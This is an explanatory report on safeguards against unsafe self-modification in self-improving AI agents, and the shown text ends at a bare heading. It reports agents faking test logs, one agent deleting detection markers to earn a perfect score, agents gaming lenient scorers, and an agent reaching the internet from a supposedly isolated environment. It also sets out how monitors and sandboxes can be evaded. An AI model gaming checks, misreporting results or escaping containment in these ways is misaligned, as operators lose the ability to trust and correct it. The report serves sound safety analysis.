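# Preventing, detecting and correcting unsafe self-modification in AI systems

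## How a system evolves by rewriting itself, and what can go wrong

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to the parts that determine its later behaviour. These may be its program code, its written instructions (prompts), its tools, its stored memory, or the numerical weights of its neural network. Most such systems today are agents, in which a language model repeatedly reads the state of its task and takes an action, such as running a command, until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent. This includes prompts, tool definitions, memory stores and the code that coordinates them. A harness is largely ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit code can usually edit its own harness too.

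In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward (recounted in Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Nobody can supply such proofs for a modern agent. Whether a new search tool helps a language model, for example, depends on the model's training and the task, and the only practical way to find out is to try it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), published in 2025 by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, therefore tests changes instead of proving that they will help. It is a self-modifying evolutionary system that produces changed copies of itself, scores them, and builds further copies from those it keeps.

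A test is weaker than a proof, so a harmful change can pass it. The safety problem is to prevent such changes, detect the ones that get through, and undo them.

### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with one deliberately simple agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, and had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the harness, a Python codebase, could evolve. The system stores its working versions in an archive, which at first held only this agent.

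Each generation opens with the choice of a parent. The program draws one from the archive at random, with odds that favour versions that score well and have few children so far. If α is the share of test tasks an agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, the agent's weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth of them gets 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are roughly equally likely to be chosen. Even an agent that solves no tasks has a small chance of being chosen.

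Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. Its prompt also contained the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which made cheating possible because the proposed changes could have put the answers into the code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of this.

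The parent then carries out the proposal as a coding task on its own repository. In one case, the parent replaced the command that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a single exact passage of text, and wrote tests for the new command. Many later versions descended from the resulting agent, number 24 in the run.

The new version goes to the evaluator, the tests and scoring code that measure how good a version is. In the main run this was SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Testing costs money, so it happens in stages. Ten tasks show whether the agent can edit code at all, and fifty more give a rough score. The agent gets a further 140 only if it has solved over 40% of the first sixty and ranks among the two best in the archive. The first sixty tasks all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so most versions were scored only on how well they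 resolved issues in those two codebases.

Finally, the system decides whether to store the new version in the archive. It keeps any version that compiles and can still edit a codebase, even one that does not beat its parent. The archive also records the lineage, meaning which version came from which and what changed. An agent's descendants are all the later versions that inherited something from it, directly or through other versions. In the lineage of the best agent from the SWE-bench run, the versions at iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents but still led to better ones.

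The 2025 run went through 80 iterations in about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that spans several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are now dated, but two comparison runs on SWE-bench still help explain the gains. When the original agent did all the editing, so that improvements never fed back into the editor, the best score reached only 39.0%. When the system kept only its latest working version instead of an archive, it reached 23.0%. Much of the gain came from letting improved agents do the editing and from keeping old versions, and these same two features allow a bad change to persist.

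Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the run could still edit code. The rest could not continue the self-improvement process, and the archive's entry rule, which required only working code and the ability to edit, discarded them.

### What later systems can change

The DGM could rewrite only its own codebase. The archive, the choice of parents, the diagnosis step and the evaluator belonged to the fixed part, which the system could not change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the field as making more of the system editable in stages. First a fixed loop improves some product, then the agent itself becomes editable, and then the process that generates the edits becomes editable too.

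Hyperagents, which first appeared in March 2026, took that last step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, merged two roles into one editable program: a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites agents, itself included. There is no handcrafted diagnosis. The meta agent can inspect earlier versions and their results, and its initial instruction tells it to modify any part of the codebase. Over 100 iterations the system learned to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, going from an accuracy of 0 to 0.710 on unseen papers. (The zero flatters the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.)

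Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the editable meta agent's improvements transferred to a new task. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze the meta agent, and had them improve a grader of olympiad mathematics. Within 50 iterations, the grader's accuracy rose from 0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent typically made no progress on the same task. The evolved versions had acquired a performance tracker and a persistent memory, although they had not been instructed to add the memory.

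The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model and the number of iterations stayed fixed. In a side experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Its rules did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the handwritten rule, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Other systems extend self-modification in different ways. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites all the source code that runs it, but cannot change the model or a fixed interface for executing commands. The system in *Harness^2* (2026) accumulates harness changes during use, with no correct answers to check them against. *HELIX* (2026) lets the model and harness evolve together, and in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) the model writes programs that edit its own weights directly.

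How much a system gains by rewriting itself is in dispute. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, given equal feedback and total computation, automatic harness evolution does not consistently beat using more computation on each task, and that its gains carry over poorly to new tasks. This is a reason to doubt the more optimistic forecasts, but it does little to reduce safety concerns, since a change that doesn't improve the score can still do damage.

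### Why this differs from updates and training

In an ordinary software update, a developer writes the change for a reason they can state, and a colleague can review it before release. In ordinary model training, engineers choose the data and the schedule. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents by who initiates the change. The agent changes itself based on its own experience, and the change must last beyond the task that prompted it. The DGM proposed its own changes, evaluated them on a benchmark and passed them on to its descendants without a human approving each one, although people monitored the runs and could read the lineage.

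Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, normally adjusts how the model chooses among a fixed set of actions. Ren and colleagues point out that a harness edit can add a tool that gives the model new actions. However, harness edits are explicit and readable, and they are easier to reverse than changes to weights.

The most important difference for safety is selection by score. Suppose an edit gives an agent a better search tool but also deletes a check that made it ask before removing files. No task in the benchmark depends on that check, so the new version scores well and is more likely to be drawn as a parent. Its children then inherit both the better tool and the missing check. This can happen without anyone intending it, and no step in the loop counteracts it.

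Worse, the harmful edit may be what raises the score. This is called objective hacking, where the measured score goes up while the problem it was meant to measure stays unsolved. Chen and colleagues treat the evaluator as the weak point of the whole field. Their main distinction is between systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator and systems that also alter the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the work they survey is of the first kind, and so is the DGM by that definition. Hyperagents is harder to classify because it keeps the external evaluator but makes much of the machinery editable.

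### Four kinds of unsafe self-modification

A useful way to sort unsafe self-modifications is by what the change damages.

1. Tampering with the evaluator: the change corrupts the tests, the scoring code or the evidence they depend on. In one DGM experiment an agent removed the markers that a detector needed, and received a perfect score.
2. Losing a safety behaviour: the change removes or weakens something that held the system back from harm. An agent might shorten its own prompt and drop the line that tells it to ask before deleting files.
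3. Gaining access or authority nobody granted: the change widens what the system can reach or decide. An agent might write itself a tool that picks up a stored password and logs in to an outside server.
4. Losing the ability to function or be repaired: the change leaves a version that no longer works, or that its operators can no longer inspect and fix. Nearly half of the DGM's new agents could not edit code; an agent that switched off its own logging would be a quieter case.

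The kinds overlap. A tool that gives an agent write access to the scoring code, for example, belongs to both the first and the third. It is still useful to separate them because selection affects them very differently. Tampering with the evaluator raises the score, so selection spreads it. Broken agents score badly or fail to enter the archive, so the process mostly filters them out. Lost safety behaviours and extra access may not change the score, in which case they spread by chance, when a version that has them does well for other reasons. They may also raise the score slightly, since an agent that skips a confirmation step finishes more tasks before the time limit. Researchers have measured a gradual loss of safety behaviour in self-evolving agents.

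None of the four requires bad intent. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents, but one of those agents had disabled a detector.

### Unsafe changes and unsafe actions

A system can also misbehave without changing itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's public account of the project, describes an agent that should have run a set of unit tests. The model instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had run and passed. The log then became part of the model's working context, and the agent continued as though its code had passed. This action was unsafe, but it left the agent's code, prompts and tools unchanged. Restoring an earlier version would have achieved little, because that version could have produced the same fake log.

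Removing the markers was an unsafe change. It altered the agent's code, so every later run of that version would have lacked the markers, and so would its descendants unless a later edit restored them.

An agent can turn a bad action into a bad self-modification without any change to its code, by saving the result to memory. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's lasting configuration from the temporary state of a single task, such as the conversation so far, which the system normally discards when the task ends. A fake test log in the temporary state is discarded with it. But if the agent saves the false result to a persistent memory of the kind that Hyperagents evolved, later versions will read it and build on it.

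## The three categories defined, and one incident sorted

Prevention makes an unsafe change impossible, detection reveals when one happens, and correction restores the system afterwards. A measure that looks like one of these often turns out to be another. To tell them apart, it helps to start from a specific behaviour, such as a new version deleting the line in its prompt that tells it to ask before removing files, because "unsafe self-modification" is too vague to test a safeguard against.

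### Prevention

A safeguard prevents a named behaviour if no sequence of permitted operations leads to it. Suppose the system starts in state $s_0$ and the safeguard leaves it a set of permitted operations $P$. Let $R(s_0,P)$ be all the states the system can reach by applying those operations in any order, any number of times, and let $U$ be the states in which the unsafe behaviour has occurred. The safeguard prevents the behaviour exactly when

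$$R(s_0,P)\cap U=\varnothing$$

This definition does not involve probability. If an agent's process has no permission to write to the scoring file, and no other permitted operation changes the file or the permission, every attempt to change the file will fail.

The guarantee then depends on whether $P$ covers everything the system can do. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) assumes that its agent can write new rules for itself, read and write files in its workspace, and act on any rule in force. It also assumes that the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate that determines which rules become permanent, the stored cases that the gate replays, or the record of what the gate has approved, because none of the agent's tools can reach them. The guarantee would no longer hold if one tool had an overlooked path to the evaluator.

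In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, a study of attacks on self-modifying coding agents, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found such an oversight in the published code of both the DGM and Hyperagents. The set-up for some benchmarks kept the hidden tests out of the agent's working files but left them in the repository's version history, where a model could recover them with ordinary commands.

### Detection

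A detector produces a signal when the named behaviour occurs or has occurred. Three quantities describe how well it works. The hit rate $h$ is the share of unsafe changes that set it off, the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless changes that do, and the delay is the time between the change and the signal.

A high hit rate can still leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. If a fraction $p$ of all changes is unsafe, the share of alarms that are genuine is

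$$\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

If one change in a hundred is unsafe, a detector that catches 90% of unsafe changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will produce alarms that are genuine only about 15% of the time. Reviewers who dismiss about five false alarms for every real one may start to skim the alerts.

In an evolutionary system, detection delay is best counted in generations, because a bad version can produce descendants before anyone notices it. If each version produces two children, an alarm after one generation leaves two descendants to examine, and an alarm after five leaves 62.

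Detecting a fault doesn't repair it, and an agent that can repair a fault may still fail to notice it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) measured detection and repair separately on the same failures. Agents in five task domains improved their programs and wrote checks meant to catch failures. In four of the domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures, but the agents repaired most of the missed ones when called on to do so. Telling the agents what the checks were for closed most of this gap for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not for the open models. These were failures at ordinary tasks, so the rates may not carry over to unsafe self-modification, but the gap is a good reason to ask for separate detection and repair rates.

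### Correction

A correction removes an unsafe change and restores an earlier acceptable state. Like a detector, it has a delay. It also has a scope, which is the list of things it restores. An operator who doesn't know the scope can't tell what a rollback will restore.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) treats an agent as four components: model weights, system prompt, tool definitions and skills. In its running example, an airline's agent has been cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The platform's improvement loop adds an instruction to confirm before any cancellation, a language model approves the edit, and the new prompt goes live. If this edit turns out badly, the platform can easily undo it by restoring the old text, which it kept. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, is harder to undo if the platform kept no copy of the old weights. The platform then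 has to generate the undo as a new change and get it approved again. Some effects also lie outside all four components. Restoring the prompt does not bring back a refund that the agent has already issued, so the platform must track such effects separately, at the tool that caused them.

A repair can also be limited in scope because it doesn't reach descendants. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the object that caused it, and repairing whatever inherited from that object. An operator who stops an agent in the middle of deleting a folder has blocked an event, but the faulty prompt is still there. Replacing the prompt repairs that version, but any children that copied the old prompt still have the fault.

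### Three questions that sort a safeguard

Once someone has named the behaviour, three questions sort any measure against it:

1. Could the behaviour still happen? If not, within the stated assumptions, the measure is prevention.
2. Would anyone learn of it? If so, the measure is detection, and the next thing to ask for is its hit rate, false-alarm rate and delay.
3. What would be put back? If there is anything on the list, the measure is correction, and the list is its scope.

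Whether a safeguard counts as prevention, detection or correction depends on the behaviour in question. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections that the operator supplies. If an agent tries to delete files on the host computer and the sandbox has no escape route, the attempt fails, so the sandbox is prevention. But an agent might instead delete a safety check from its own code, which sits inside the sandbox and which the agent has permission to edit. The sandbox doesn't block that deletion, report it or restore the check, so it is not a safeguard against this behaviour.

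So the question "is a sandbox prevention?" can't be answered as it stands. A measure can also belong to more than one category. A sandbox that logs blocked attempts and alerts an operator also detects them, and rebuilding the sandbox from a clean image after every run corrects any changes to its temporary files.

### Discouragement is not prevention

Discouragement covers measures that make a behaviour less likely but leave it possible. A developer might tell the agent not to do something, train the model against it, choose a better-behaved model, or word the task so that the idea is less likely to come up. These measures take little effort and often work well, but they have many chances to fail in an evolutionary system.

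Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking an instruction in each generation, independent of the other generations. The chance of at least one breach in $n$ generations is then $1-0.99^n$. This is 55% over 80 generations, the length of the DGM's main run, and 78% over 150. Assuming independence is optimistic, because selection spreads any breach that raises the score.

Preventive controls can fail, as when a sandbox has a bug or an administrator sets permissions wrongly, but they differ from instructions in more than how often they fail. A permission check fails when an assumption behind it is false, and an engineer can find that assumption and fix it. An instruction can fail even when every assumption behind it holds, because the model may produce a different output this time. An operator who counts an instruction as prevention sees no need for a detector behind it.

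### The marker incident

A real case from the DGM began with the faked test logs, which tended to appear when the conversation grew very long. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model generated a report of six Django tests passing in 0.001 seconds, with an explanation that this speed was expected because the tests only imitated the database program.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the DGM the goal of eliminating this fault. They ran it for 150 iterations and scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a model that faked tool use on one task would probably do so on others. An agent could earn up to one point per task for a log free of faked tool use. If the log was clean, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

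To detect faked tool calls, the scoring relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function searched for these markers in the text the model itself had produced. A marker there meant that the model was imitating the record of a tool call.

To protect this arrangement, the researchers instructed the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it while it modified itself. They had found that objective hacking happened more often when the agent could see those functions.

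Agent 96 in the run scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, without hacking. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls to catch fakes better, then tried several remedies, such as removing a claimed tool result from the model's text when no tool had run.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the code that wrote the markers with code that recorded the tool's name, input and result in a different format. The comment beside it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and the edit would look like routine tidying to someone who didn't know what the markers were for. But the checking function searched for the markers, which the agent's code no longer wrote. It found none, so the agent got full marks although the model could still fake its tool calls.

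### Sorting the measures in the incident

The behaviour to sort against is an agent removing the markers from its own code.

The instruction was discouragement. The agent could still remove the markers, and did.

Hiding the checking functions is harder to categorise. If the unwanted behaviour is reading those functions to design a way around them, then hiding them was prevention, provided that the agent had no other route to the code. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from defeating the check, and for that purpose hiding the functions was discouragement. It made hacking rarer but did not rule it out, because Agent 114 could make the checking function useless without seeing it.

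The markers and the checking function together formed a detector for faked tool use, but they were not meant to detect their own removal. The agent could edit half of this detector, the code that wrote the markers. Removing that code reduced the hit rate to zero, and the only visible sign was an excellent score.

A review of the lineage caught the removal. The lineage is a record, and it works as a detector only when a person or program reads it and raises an alarm. Sakana AI credits the lineage with letting the researchers catch the removals quickly, and adds that more work is needed to prevent such attempts. The company does not report what share of removals the review caught, and that share would be hard to calculate because removals the reviewers missed would not appear in the count. A perfect score after two modifications also tends to attract attention, and reviewers might not have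 read the same edit in an agent that scored 1.3.

Discarding the branch would be correction. It would remove the code of agent 114 and any descendants, but it wouldn't recover the iterations spent on them or make the edit less likely to recur, since the same model, working towards the same score, could produce it again in another branch.

None of these measures prevented the removal. Preventing it would have meant moving the code that writes the markers into the fixed part of the system, where deleting it would not be permitted.

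### The DGM's full list of safeguards

The safety discussion and ethics statement by Zhang and colleagues describe a longer list of precautions for the whole project. The table sorts them, along with two design features that also limit what the system can do: the fixed archive and selection process, and the frozen models.

| Safeguard | Behaviour it addresses | Category | What it leaves possible |
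|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandbox | Altering the host computer | Prevention, if there is no escape route | Any edit to the agent's own code |
| Time limit on each execution | A run that never ends | Prevention | A harmful edit within the limit |
| Resource limits | Exhausting the host's capacity | Prevention | Waste within the limits |
| Limited network access | Contacting a blocked address | Prevention | Misuse of an allowed connection |
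| Fixed archive and parent selection | Rewriting the rule that picks parents | Prevention | Gaming the score that the rule uses |
| Frozen models | Changing the model's weights | Prevention | Prompts that make the same model behave worse |
| Narrow goal of better coding scores | Developing unrelated harmful abilities | Discouragement | Such abilities as a by-product |
| Monitoring of scores and code changes | A visible unsafe edit | Detection, with unknown hit rate | Edits that reviewers overlook |
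| Complete lineage in the archive | An unsafe edit of unknown origin | A record that detection and correction both need | Everything, until someone reads it |
| Rollback to a stored version | Continued use of an unsafe version | Correction of the agent's code | Effects outside the code |
| No use in real development work | Damage to real software projects | Prevention, for the researchers' own use | Use of the published code by others |
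| Release with default sandboxing and documentation, and without components that grant elevated access | Unsafe use by others | Discouragement | Users who remove the sandbox or add access |

The measures in the prevention rows all protect things outside the agent's codebase: the host, the network, the archive, the weights and other people's software. Inside the codebase, where the self-modification takes place, the listed measures are monitoring and rollback. This design is reasonable for a research project, where the worst likely outcome of a bad edit is a useless agent, but it would be weak for a system whose own code contained important safety checks.

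The safety discussion limits modifications to the agent's own Python codebase, but the ethics statement gives the limit as the codebase "and evaluation harnesses". The added phrase may only describe the experimental setting. Taken literally, though, it would let the agent modify part of the evaluator, and the list would then contain no prevention against tampering with that part. Anyone reusing the design would need to check the permissions in the code to see which reading is right.

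### Where the scheme comes from

The three category names are standard in information security. ISO/IEC 27002, an international reference set of security controls, introduced attributes for grouping the controls in its third edition (ISO, 2022). According to ISO27001security, a website about these standards, each of the 93 controls is tagged as one or more of preventive, detective and corrective, depending on when in an incident it acts. A separate attribute divides the timeline more finely into identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

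Sorting controls by stage is less strict than sorting them by which states the system can reach. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. A preventive control in this sense acts before the incident but need not make it impossible, so an instruction to the agent would qualify. The standard comes close to the idea of discouragement where it says that a security policy can only maintain risk, whereas compliance with the policy can modify it.

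Much of the theory comes from fault-tolerant computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis combined error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system. Joint committees of engineers worked on a common vocabulary from 1980, and many engineers still use the version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. A fault is dormant until it causes an error. In the marker incident, the edit was the fault and the false score was the error. If the researchers had accepted agent 114 as the solution to faked tool use, that would have been the failure.

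Avižienis and colleagues list four means of dealing with faults. Fault prevention keeps faults from occurring or entering the system, fault tolerance avoids failures despite faults, fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many there are and what they will do. Detection and correction both fall under two of these means: fault tolerance, where a system detects an error and recovers from it during operation, and fault removal, where engineers verify the system, diagnose faults and correct them. A system can recover by rollback, which returns it to a saved state, or by rollforward, which takes it to a new state without the detected error. It may try rollback first and turn to rollforward if the error persists.

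They call the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique its coverage. One kind of coverage is the probability that the technique works when a fault of the expected class has occurred. For a detector, this is the hit rate. Another is how closely the faults that the designers assumed match those that occur. A safeguard can therefore handle every fault its designers expected and still fail. The DGM's checking function was designed for a model that imitates markers, but the agent removed them.

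Two of their principles apply to the DGM almost unchanged. The first is that it is essential to protect fault-tolerance mechanisms from the faults that might affect them. The DGM protected its checking function but not the marker code. The second is that running the same design again helps only against elusive faults, which may not recur on a second attempt. A solid fault recurs every time, so the system needs a second, separately designed implementation. Discarding agent 114 and continuing with the same model and the same score amounts to running the same design again, and whether it helps depends on how reliably that combination produces the hack.

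Avižienis and colleagues regard all four means as goals that designers can rarely if ever fully reach, because designers are human, and conclude that only a combination of the means will work. This report defines prevention more narrowly, as a goal that designers can reach for a single named behaviour under stated assumptions. The definition does not cover behaviours that nobody has named.

### Rival schemes

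*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, uses five types of control instead of three. It adds containment, which limits the effects of a successful attack, and recovery, which supports the response after an incident. Of the 452 safeguards in the literature it reviews, it classes 247 as preventive, 141 as detective, 48 as containment, 14 as corrective and 2 as recovery. Strikingly few are corrective, though these counts reflect what researchers write about, which may differ from what operators use.

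They define a preventive control as one that seeks to block an attack, so the 247 include measures that only discourage one. Only 278 of the 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard had been tested, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32 of those. A sandbox counts as containment in this scheme because it does not stop malicious text from reaching the agent. That is correct if the behaviour to be prevented is the agent reading the text, but if it is damage to the host, the sandbox is preventive. Having a separate containment category reminds designers to plan for attacks that get through, but the label assumes one choice of behaviour. Logging raises a similar problem, since the review lists it under both detection and recovery. Truong-Le and colleagues report that agreement between their coders varied, particularly for some of the safeguard assignments.

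Roesner and Kohno sort defences for self-modifying agents into prevention, detection and recovery, which looks like the scheme used here. They consider an attack in which a poisoned benchmark leads an agent to evolve the habit of writing insecure code. Their preventive measures are stronger models, better design of the harness and its prompts, and security cues in the wording of tasks. For detection, they list conventional code review and testing, review by language models, and human supervision. The only recovery method they list is further evolution on a benchmark meant to remove the contamination.

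By the first sorting question, nearly everything Roesner and Kohno list under prevention is discouragement. A stronger model may be less likely to write the insecure code, but it still can, and in their own experiments one model resisted the attack in one harness but not in two others. They acknowledge this limit, hoping for defences that make the attack "if not impossible, at least less likely". Their headings show developers what each defence is for and that recovery is nearly empty, but not whether a defence under "prevention" rules anything out.

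Chen and colleagues sort defences by where they intervene. Their framework, SAVER, is named after its steps: the substrate that holds a piece of stored influence, the adaptation that changes it, the safety violation that results, the exposure at which someone could observe it, and the response. The responses run in order along this path. Admission and promotion gates control what the system may keep. Transition and activation gates control what a stored item may do later. Monitoring and containment act during an incident. Recovery deals with what remains and includes a way for users to challenge the system's stored state.

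This ordering reveals a case that does not clearly fit under Roesner and Kohno's headings. A system may store a web page as background reading but refuse to let any instruction in it trigger a tool. Under the three questions, this activation gate does nothing about unsafe text being stored, but it may prevent that text from being used. A developer who thinks only of keeping bad material out could easily miss this option.

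The ordering doesn't show how strong each safeguard is. The activation gates in the survey include CaMeL, which works out the permitted flow of control from the user's trusted request and enforces limits on each tool call in code. The same part of the survey describes a method that asks a model to consider whether personal information in its memory is making a harmful request look acceptable. In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 27.4%. Both methods intervene between memory and action, but CaMeL can rule out a particular tool call, while the other method only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

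The schemes can differ widely in how they classify the same safeguard, such as a language model that reviews each proposed edit. Roesner and Kohno place such a reviewer under detection, while in the survey's terms it is a promotion gate. Under the sorting questions, it detects some cases of the behaviour "an unsafe edit enters the lasting system" but prevents none with certainty, because it may approve an unsafe edit, as one reviewer did in Roesner and Kohno's tests. They suggest enforcing the reviewer's veto mechanically, whatever the benchmark score. That would prevent a different behaviour, the adoption of an edit that the reviewer has rejected, but unsafe edits that it approves would still get in.

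## Prevention: putting unsafe changes out of the system's reach

Moving the marker code out of agent 114's reach would have prevented the agent from deleting it, and most prevention in a self-modifying system works the same way. The designer divides the system into a changeable part and a fixed part, puts whatever must survive into the fixed part, and closes every path from the changeable part to the fixed part.

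The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) draws this division unusually clearly. It works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit, and it can also rewrite its own harness. In six days of October 2026, it worked on fourteen problems and improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information.

### Where the line runs

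The Infinity Machine has a changeable part, the genome, and a fixed part, the kernel. The genome holds the agents' prompts, tools and skills, along with a "playbook" of advice drawn from earlier runs and the procedure of the meta agent, which proposes changes to all of these. The kernel holds the scorers, the archive, the budget controls and the gate that admits changes. Ganesan puts anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade in the kernel.

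The rule has to cover both a safeguard's code and the information it reads. The DGM's researchers hid the checking functions from the agent, but those functions searched a log that the agent's code produced. The Infinity Machine's kernel scores each solution in a separate sandbox and records tool calls itself, so an edit like agent 114's would achieve nothing there.

Protecting the final assessment from modification is not enough to make self-modification safe. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines harness evolution so that a new version may revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment, which includes the scoring and the records that determine the result. However, the paper lists sandboxes, permissions and approvals among the harness components, so a system could satisfy the definition and still let an agent loosen its own sandbox. Wei and colleagues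 therefore call for independent safeguards on what the system learns, what privileges it has while running, and which consequential actions it takes. In practice, both the scorer and whatever enforces permissions need to be beyond the agent's control.

### The barriers around a run

Every agent run in the Infinity Machine starts in a fresh container, a common kind of sandbox, so a program that one agent leaves running cannot carry over into the next run. An agent can write its solution but cannot tamper with the installed software, because the container's system files are read-only.

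Network access is off by default, which stops an agent from downloading a published answer, logging in to an outside service or sending data away. Two phases of the system's autonomous mode, in which agents choose their own research problem, are an exception because they need the internet to look up what other researchers have achieved. An ordinary web request can also send data out, so during those phases preventing leaks depends on the container holding nothing secret.

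The kernel's code, the scorers it runs, the hidden test data and the operator's credentials are never in an agent's container. Leaving them out protects them better than permission settings would, because a mistake in the settings can't expose a file that isn't there. The designer still has to look for copies, such as the hidden tests that Roesner and Kohno found in a repository's version history.

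A spending limit works only if the agent cannot reset the counter. The Infinity Machine's kernel keeps the count outside the container and checks it before each call to the language model. By default, the kernel ends a run at the next call once the run has cost $4, so a run can overshoot by about the price of one call. Ganesan added this cap after a single run cost $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. The older session budget had only stopped new runs from starting.

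All these barriers work only if the system is actually isolated. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that in September 2026 an AI agent reached the internet from an environment its designers had meant to isolate, and that OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. The environment permitted an operation that nobody had listed. People who run such systems need to try to break out of their own sandboxes, because the design documents will not include such operations.

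### One edit on its way through the kernel

So far, The Infinity Machine has put one of its own changes through the full gate. After 16 early runs, a review step wrote four pieces of advice for the playbook. One was for agents to list the methods that earlier runs had tried and pick a new one, and another was to run a one-minute pilot before committing a large budget. The advice was harmless, but the path it took shows what each of the kernel's rules can exclude.

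| Rule | Result for the playbook edit | Unsafe change it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only genome files may change, and kernel files must stay identical to the byte | Passed | Rewriting the scorer, gate, archive or budget controls | Any edit to prompts, tools or procedures |
| At most 12 files may change | Passed | Rewriting a large harness in one step | A harmful edit to one line |
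| Neither of two sets of test tasks may lose more than 0.03 | Passed: 0.944 against 0.927, and 1.000 against 1.000 | Adopting a version that scores clearly worse on these tasks | Harm that the tasks do not measure |
| A gain above 0.3 waits for a human | Not triggered | Automatic adoption after a suspicious leap | Cheating for a smaller gain |
| Cost may be at most 1.5 times the current version's | Failed, at 2.02 times | Adopting a much more expensive version | Removing a safety check to save money |

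The first rule is prevention in the strict sense, and it deals with tampering with the evaluator, the first of the four kinds of unsafe change. The rules about scores and cost depend on the quality of five tasks: parsing a data file, planning a route, colouring a graph, merging intervals and packing bins. None of these tasks gives an agent a reason to ask permission for anything.

Suppose the meta agent proposes to remove a prompt line that tells the agent to ask before deleting files. The edit changes one file, which is in the genome. The scores stay the same and the cost may fall slightly, so the kernel would accept the edit. If the meta agent instead proposed a new safety check that doubled the cost, the kernel would reject it for the same reason it rejected the playbook edit.

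Two of the numerical limits are also weaker than they look. A gain above 0.3 calls in a human, but scores run from 0 to 1 and the current version already had 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the other, so this rule could not have been triggered. The cost limit is relative to the current version, so five accepted edits that each raised the cost by half would leave it at 7.6 times the original. The $4 cap on each run is fixed.

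A scorer that no agent can edit can still be wrong. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In one task, they had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, and the scorer counted the network's parameters. Within two and a half minutes, a session had cut the count from five to one by rewriting four of the parameters as constants in the program. The kernel prevented tampering with the scorer, but it did not prevent this objective hacking, which changed no kernel files. Hidden test sums would not have exposed the trick either, because the network still added correctly.

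The gate rejected the playbook edit, so every discovery came from the original genome, and the kernel has not yet been tested against a long series of self-modifications. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them. The argument for the kernel therefore depends mainly on how it is built.

### Every route to self-change

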